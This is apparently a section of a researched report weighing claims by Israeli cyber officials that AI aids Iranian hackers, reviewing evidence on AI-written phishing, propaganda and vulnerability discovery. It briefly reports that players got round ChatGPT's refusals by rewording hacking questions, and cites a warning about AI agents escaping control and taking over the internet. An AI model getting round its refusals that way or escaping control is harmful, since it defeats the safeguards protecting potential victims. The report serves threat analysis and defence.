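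Karadi also told the January conference that the INCD had handled more than 26,000 cyberattacks in 2025, 55% more than in 2024. He was almost certainly counting reports rather than confirmed attacks, since CTech gives the same 55% increase for reports to the INCD's hotline. The hotline received 26,500 reports in 2025, including 13,700 about phishing. Total reports averaged about 73 a day, up from 47 in 2024, so the fall in reports after the first months of the war did not last. Karadi did not attribute the increase to AI. AI may have contributed, but so may the 12-day war with Iran in June 2025.

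### Why the two men's claims differ

Portnoy never named an attacker when he spoke about AI, and he mentioned its use only in social media campaigns. Karadi has named Iran and described several techniques, from better Hebrew to automated hacking. He has also answered a question that Portnoy left open, saying that AI increases the attacker's existing advantage. He argues that an attacker needs one tool, one target and one moment, while a national defender must protect many organisations all the time. His evidence is better than Portnoy's but still thin, because he has not publicly documented any attack in enough detail for an outsider to confirm that AI was involved.

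None of the sources explains why the two men spoke so differently, but better models are probably the main reason for Karadi's warnings about automated attacks. Portnoy left office more than a year before Anthropic unveiled Mythos, and Karadi's letter responded directly to the new generation of models. But Karadi was already predicting a war between AI agents in November 2025, so Mythos cannot account for all of his warnings.

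New incidents explain only part of what Karadi added. Iran's text messages gave him an example that Portnoy did not have, but he named no incident to support most of his other claims.

The two men's public roles probably mattered too. As a serving official, Karadi wanted access to advanced models, a permanent cyber law and more company spending on defence, and warnings about AI helped him argue for all three. Portnoy also wanted a law, but in his conference speeches he mainly urged other countries to join Israel against Iran, and evidence of Iranian attacks served that purpose better. He no longer spoke for an agency when he made his two public remarks about AI.

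## Have attackers used AI in the ways the warnings describe?

Attackers have used AI for all three tasks, but the evidence is much stronger for phishing and influence campaigns than for finding vulnerabilities. By the time Portnoy left office in March 2025, AI companies had caught Iranian groups using chatbots to write phishing messages and propaganda and to research known software flaws. OpenAI judged that this gave them little they could not have got elsewhere. In 2026, pro-Iranian accounts spread AI-made propaganda on a huge scale. Google also reported that year a zero-day attack tool that it believed criminals had developed with AI, but no public evidence shows that Iranian hackers have done this.

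### What AI could do for a hacker in 2023

The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, published *Hacking with AI*, an early study of how much generative AI could help hackers. Hamin and Scott (2024) divided an attack into stages, reviewed the research on each one and ran a small experiment.

The experiment took a week in June 2023. Four people, three of whom had no coding experience, played online games that teach the basics of hacking. In one set they searched a remote computer for hidden files and passwords, and in the other they looked for weaknesses in a website. For help, they used either ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, or Google Search and other websites. The researchers recorded how long each level took and how difficult the players found it.

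ChatGPT saved the players time when they needed a simple command. It helped less on harder levels, partly because beginners could not recognise its mistakes. One wrong answer misled a player for more than an hour. ChatGPT refused to answer many direct questions about hacking, though players could often get an answer by rewording them.

Four players are too few to measure the benefit precisely, and Hamin and Scott recommended repeating the test with newer models. The games did not involve phishing. The study's main conclusions came mostly from the research review, which found AI most useful for social engineering, or manipulating people into giving access. AI was no better than existing tools at finding vulnerabilities, but Hamin and Scott expected that to change because so many researchers were working on it.

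### Phishing

In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had cut off five state-linked hacking groups, including an Iranian one called Crimson Sandstorm. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) connected it to the Revolutionary Guard Corps. The group had used AI to write several phishing emails, including one that posed as a message from an international development agency and another that tried to lure prominent feminists to a website the attackers had built. Microsoft said the two companies had found no significant attacks that used the models they monitored. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) described the help its models could give attackers as "limited, incremental".

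Crimson Sandstorm overlaps with the group that other researchers call Imperial Kitten, which Portnoy named in his June 2024 speech. Microsoft had published its findings four months earlier, so he could have given a public example of Iranian hackers using AI, but the press account of the speech does not mention one.

That October, OpenAI's *STORM-0817* (2024) reported that another Iranian group had used ChatGPT to translate the LinkedIn profiles of Pakistani cybersecurity specialists into Persian. The group also asked for help with a program to collect data from Instagram, and appeared to be testing the program on an Iranian journalist critical of the government. Attackers do this kind of research on potential targets before writing a convincing phishing message.

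Google followed in January 2025 with *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, a report by its Threat Intelligence Group on misuse of the Gemini chatbot. Thomson reported in The Register that Google had identified more than ten Iranian groups using Gemini. One of them, APT42, used it to write phishing content and accounted for 30% of the Iranian groups' activity on it. According to TechTarget, Iranians were the heaviest users among the state-backed hackers Google had identified.

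*Iran and the Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, a review by the Israeli think tank JISS, reports that these Iranian hackers also translated text between Hebrew and Persian. This is the best outside support dating from Portnoy's term for the INCD's claim that AI was improving phishing messages to Israelis, but it does not connect Gemini to any particular message that an Israeli received.

A more direct example came in June 2025, three months after Portnoy left. *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026), by the American security company Recorded Future, cites a campaign in which a group that overlaps with APT42 used AI tools to write emails and WhatsApp messages to Israeli technology and cybersecurity experts. By February 2026, Google had found APT42 giving Gemini a target's biography and asking for a persona or scenario that would get the person to respond.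 Google Threat Intelligence Group now called language models "essential tools" for state-backed groups, a much stronger judgement than OpenAI's two years earlier.

Nobody has shown that these messages deceive more people. Hamin and Scott reviewed two studies from 2023 in which people were less likely to click on links in AI-written phishing emails than in those written by skilled humans. Newer models may do better. Recorded Future cites a rise of nearly 130% in phishing emails aimed at Gulf countries in 2026, and thinks Iran-aligned groups were very likely using AI in their messages. But the war gave attackers a reason to send more phishing emails with or without AI.

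### Influence campaigns

Portnoy's only example of attackers using AI was social media attacks, probably around 7 October 2023. The AI companies' disclosures do not identify an Iranian campaign from that time that used AI, but they document Iranian campaigns from later in his term. Microsoft described one in which an AI-generated news anchor talked about Israel's "crimes against the Palestinian people". CyberScoop's *Microsoft: Iran is refining its cyber operations* quoted the company's researchers as saying they had not seen Iranians use this technique before.

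OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) describes a campaign in which Iranian operators used ChatGPT to write articles of 700 to 900 words for five websites, some posing as progressive and others as conservative. They also used it to write short comments for more than a dozen accounts on X and one on Instagram. The subjects included the war in Gaza and the US presidential election.

OpenAI found no sign that people had shared the campaign's articles widely, and the posts it examined drew little or no response. One operator asked ChatGPT for an article arguing that Microsoft's exposure of the operation proved Iran's campaigns had more impact than Russia's or China's. The operators published in English and Spanish, so Israelis were not the main audience. As late as November 2025, JISS knew of no Iranian influence campaign that had used high-quality content against Israel.

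AI-made propaganda reached far more people during the 2026 war. Recorded Future thinks AI helped Iran most in influence campaigns. A group called Explosive Media made videos mocking Donald Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu as Lego figures, and said AI let it finish a two-minute video in about 24 hours. In another campaign, 47 fake accounts drew more than 40 million views with AI-generated scenes of American military funerals, distressed soldiers and grieving families. Hundreds of these videos probably came from only two or three prompts.

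Some of the material was in Hebrew. An account called Attack Alarm posed as an Israeli missile-warning service during the June 2025 war. After the fighting resumed in February 2026, it openly promoted Iran's side, partly with AI-generated pictures, including one implying that Netanyahu had been killed.

Iran's supporters reached a wide audience, which the 2024 campaign had failed to do, but the view counts don't measure whether they changed anyone's opinion. It is also unclear how much of the material the Iranian state made. Explosive Media claims to be independent, although its representative told the BBC that the Iranian regime was a customer. Recorded Future thinks Iran very likely hires or co-opts such groups, but found no proof that the government directly produced the most popular videos.

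### Finding vulnerabilities

During Portnoy's term, the Iranian groups that AI companies exposed asked chatbots about known weaknesses. OpenAI's *CyberAv3ngers* (2024) describes a group linked to the Revolutionary Guard Corps that attacks industrial equipment, including the controllers that run water systems. Its members asked ChatGPT about published vulnerabilities, default passwords and electricity companies in Jordan. OpenAI concluded that this gave them no new capability, since they could have got the same help from public tools.

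The group could do harm without AI. It often relied on weak or default passwords, and OpenAI lists a two-day disruption of water services in County Mayo, Ireland, in December 2023 among the group's attacks. This supports Portnoy's view that an attack does not have to be sophisticated to do harm.

Google reported a more serious development in May 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) said attackers were moving from early experiments with AI to using it on an industrial scale. Google had also found a criminal group with attack code for a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the code got around the second login check in a popular system administration tool. The criminals planned to use it against many targets, but their own errors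 probably hampered them, and the flaw now has a fix.

SiliconANGLE called this the first confirmed case of its kind. Google was more cautious. In *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, it said it "believe[d]" AI had helped develop the exploit and that its discovery "may have" prevented a wide-scale attack. The case is strong evidence that criminals can now use AI for this work, but one example cannot show how common this is.

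Iran is missing from the clearest accounts of AI-assisted vulnerability research. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* lists China, North Korea and Russia as the states whose hackers Google had seen using AI for this research. The closest Iranian example is in Ynetnews' *Google: Iran expanding AI use in cyberattacks and influence operations*, which reports that APT42 had experimented with AI to learn how software licensing systems work, in an effort to get around corporate defences.

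Security researchers have produced better evidence of what AI itself can do. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) summarised research released around Black Hat USA 2026, a security conference. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, used an automated system to examine 3,915 open-source projects, whose code is public. In two months it confirmed 14,090 vulnerabilities, 99.4% of them previously unreported, and rated about 40% as high or critical. Hamin and Scott's finding that AI was no better than existing tools is therefore out of date. Unit 42 was working for defenders, but an attacker with a comparable system could search the same code.

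Iranian hackers' best-documented technical use of AI in 2026 was writing malicious software. Recorded Future cites an analysis of a program used by MuddyWater, a group Portnoy had named in 2023. The code contained emojis, which human programmers rarely include. Recorded Future also reports that a group probably tied to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence used ChatGPT to refine code for deleting databases in an April attack on an American vehicle-tracking service.

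In another campaign, against Iranian activists and non-governmental organisations, researchers found that AI sped up the work but could not make up for the attackers' weak technical understanding. Recorded Future concluded overall that AI sped up Iran's existing methods without fundamentally changing what its hackers could do. The hackers who sabotaged an industrial refrigeration system in Israel in May 2026 needed specialist knowledge, but Recorded Future found no direct evidence that they had used AI.

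### What investigators cannot see

A fluent phishing email contains no reliable sign that AI wrote it. Investigators have better evidence when they can see the attacker's chatbot account, but even then the requests may look harmless. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that requests to translate a text, modify code or create a website can be innocent or part of an attack. Clues in computer code, such as emojis, are also uncertain, because a human programmer can use them or copy code that contains them.

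Each AI company sees only its own users. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. If they run a downloadable model on their own computers, no AI company may see them. Iran's heavy use of Gemini therefore does not prove that its hackers used AI more than Russia's or China's. Iran's hackers may have depended more on American chatbots or been easier to identify.

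The companies also have commercial interests. Recorded Future and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so they benefit when customers worry about new threats. OpenAI has an incentive to play down how much its own models helped attackers. Yet OpenAI and Recorded Future both concluded that AI mostly helped Iranian hackers do familiar things. Their agreement makes the finding more credible, though the two sources are not fully independent, because Recorded Future drew on OpenAI's disclosures.

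### Does ordinary security still work?

Sceptics argue that familiar defences can still control most of the danger from AI. Microsoft made a similar argument in 2024, saying that measures such as a second login check remained essential because attackers were using AI to improve existing methods. The research around Black Hat 2026 also found that phishing, stolen passwords and badly configured systems remained central risks.

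In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Johnson (2026) quotes several security specialists who think established controls can manage the danger from AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own. Matt Hartman, a former senior official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, said companies could monitor what agents do, restrict their permissions and detect unusual behaviour, though this would reduce capability and speed to some extent.

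Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, dismissed a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents could become capable of taking over the entire internet. Martin objected that Amodei did not explain how the attack would work or how it would escape law enforcement. Martin and Hartman were mostly discussing AI agents that escape their developers' control, so their comments are weaker evidence about human attackers who use AI.

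Speed and volume make the sceptics' advice harder to follow. In some cases in the Black Hat research, attackers took less than 30 minutes to spread beyond the first system they entered. A company that checks its security alerts once a day would notice too late. Automated searches can also uncover vulnerabilities faster than software makers can fix them, and every customer then has to install the fixes. In 2024, Hamin and Scott suspected that organisations would cope badly with a surge of even unsophisticated attacks, since so many already fell victim to phishing and vulnerable software.

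The sceptics have better evidence about attackers' methods, but their advice protects only organisations that follow it. In Israel, the INCD could not require most companies to do so.

### Verdict on each task

| Task | Documented by March 2025 | Documented since | Still uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Iranian groups used chatbots to write messages, translate text and research targets | An Iranian group used AI to write messages to Israeli experts, and APT42 used it to invent personas suited to a target | Whether AI-written messages deceive more people |
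| Influence campaigns | Iranian operators used AI for articles, comments and a fake news anchor | Pro-Iranian accounts drew tens of millions of views with AI-made videos, and one posted AI images for Israelis | Whether the campaigns changed opinions, and how much the Iranian state produced |
| Finding vulnerabilities | Iranian groups asked chatbots about known flaws | Google found a criminal group's zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped develop | Whether Iranian hackers have found a new vulnerability with AI |
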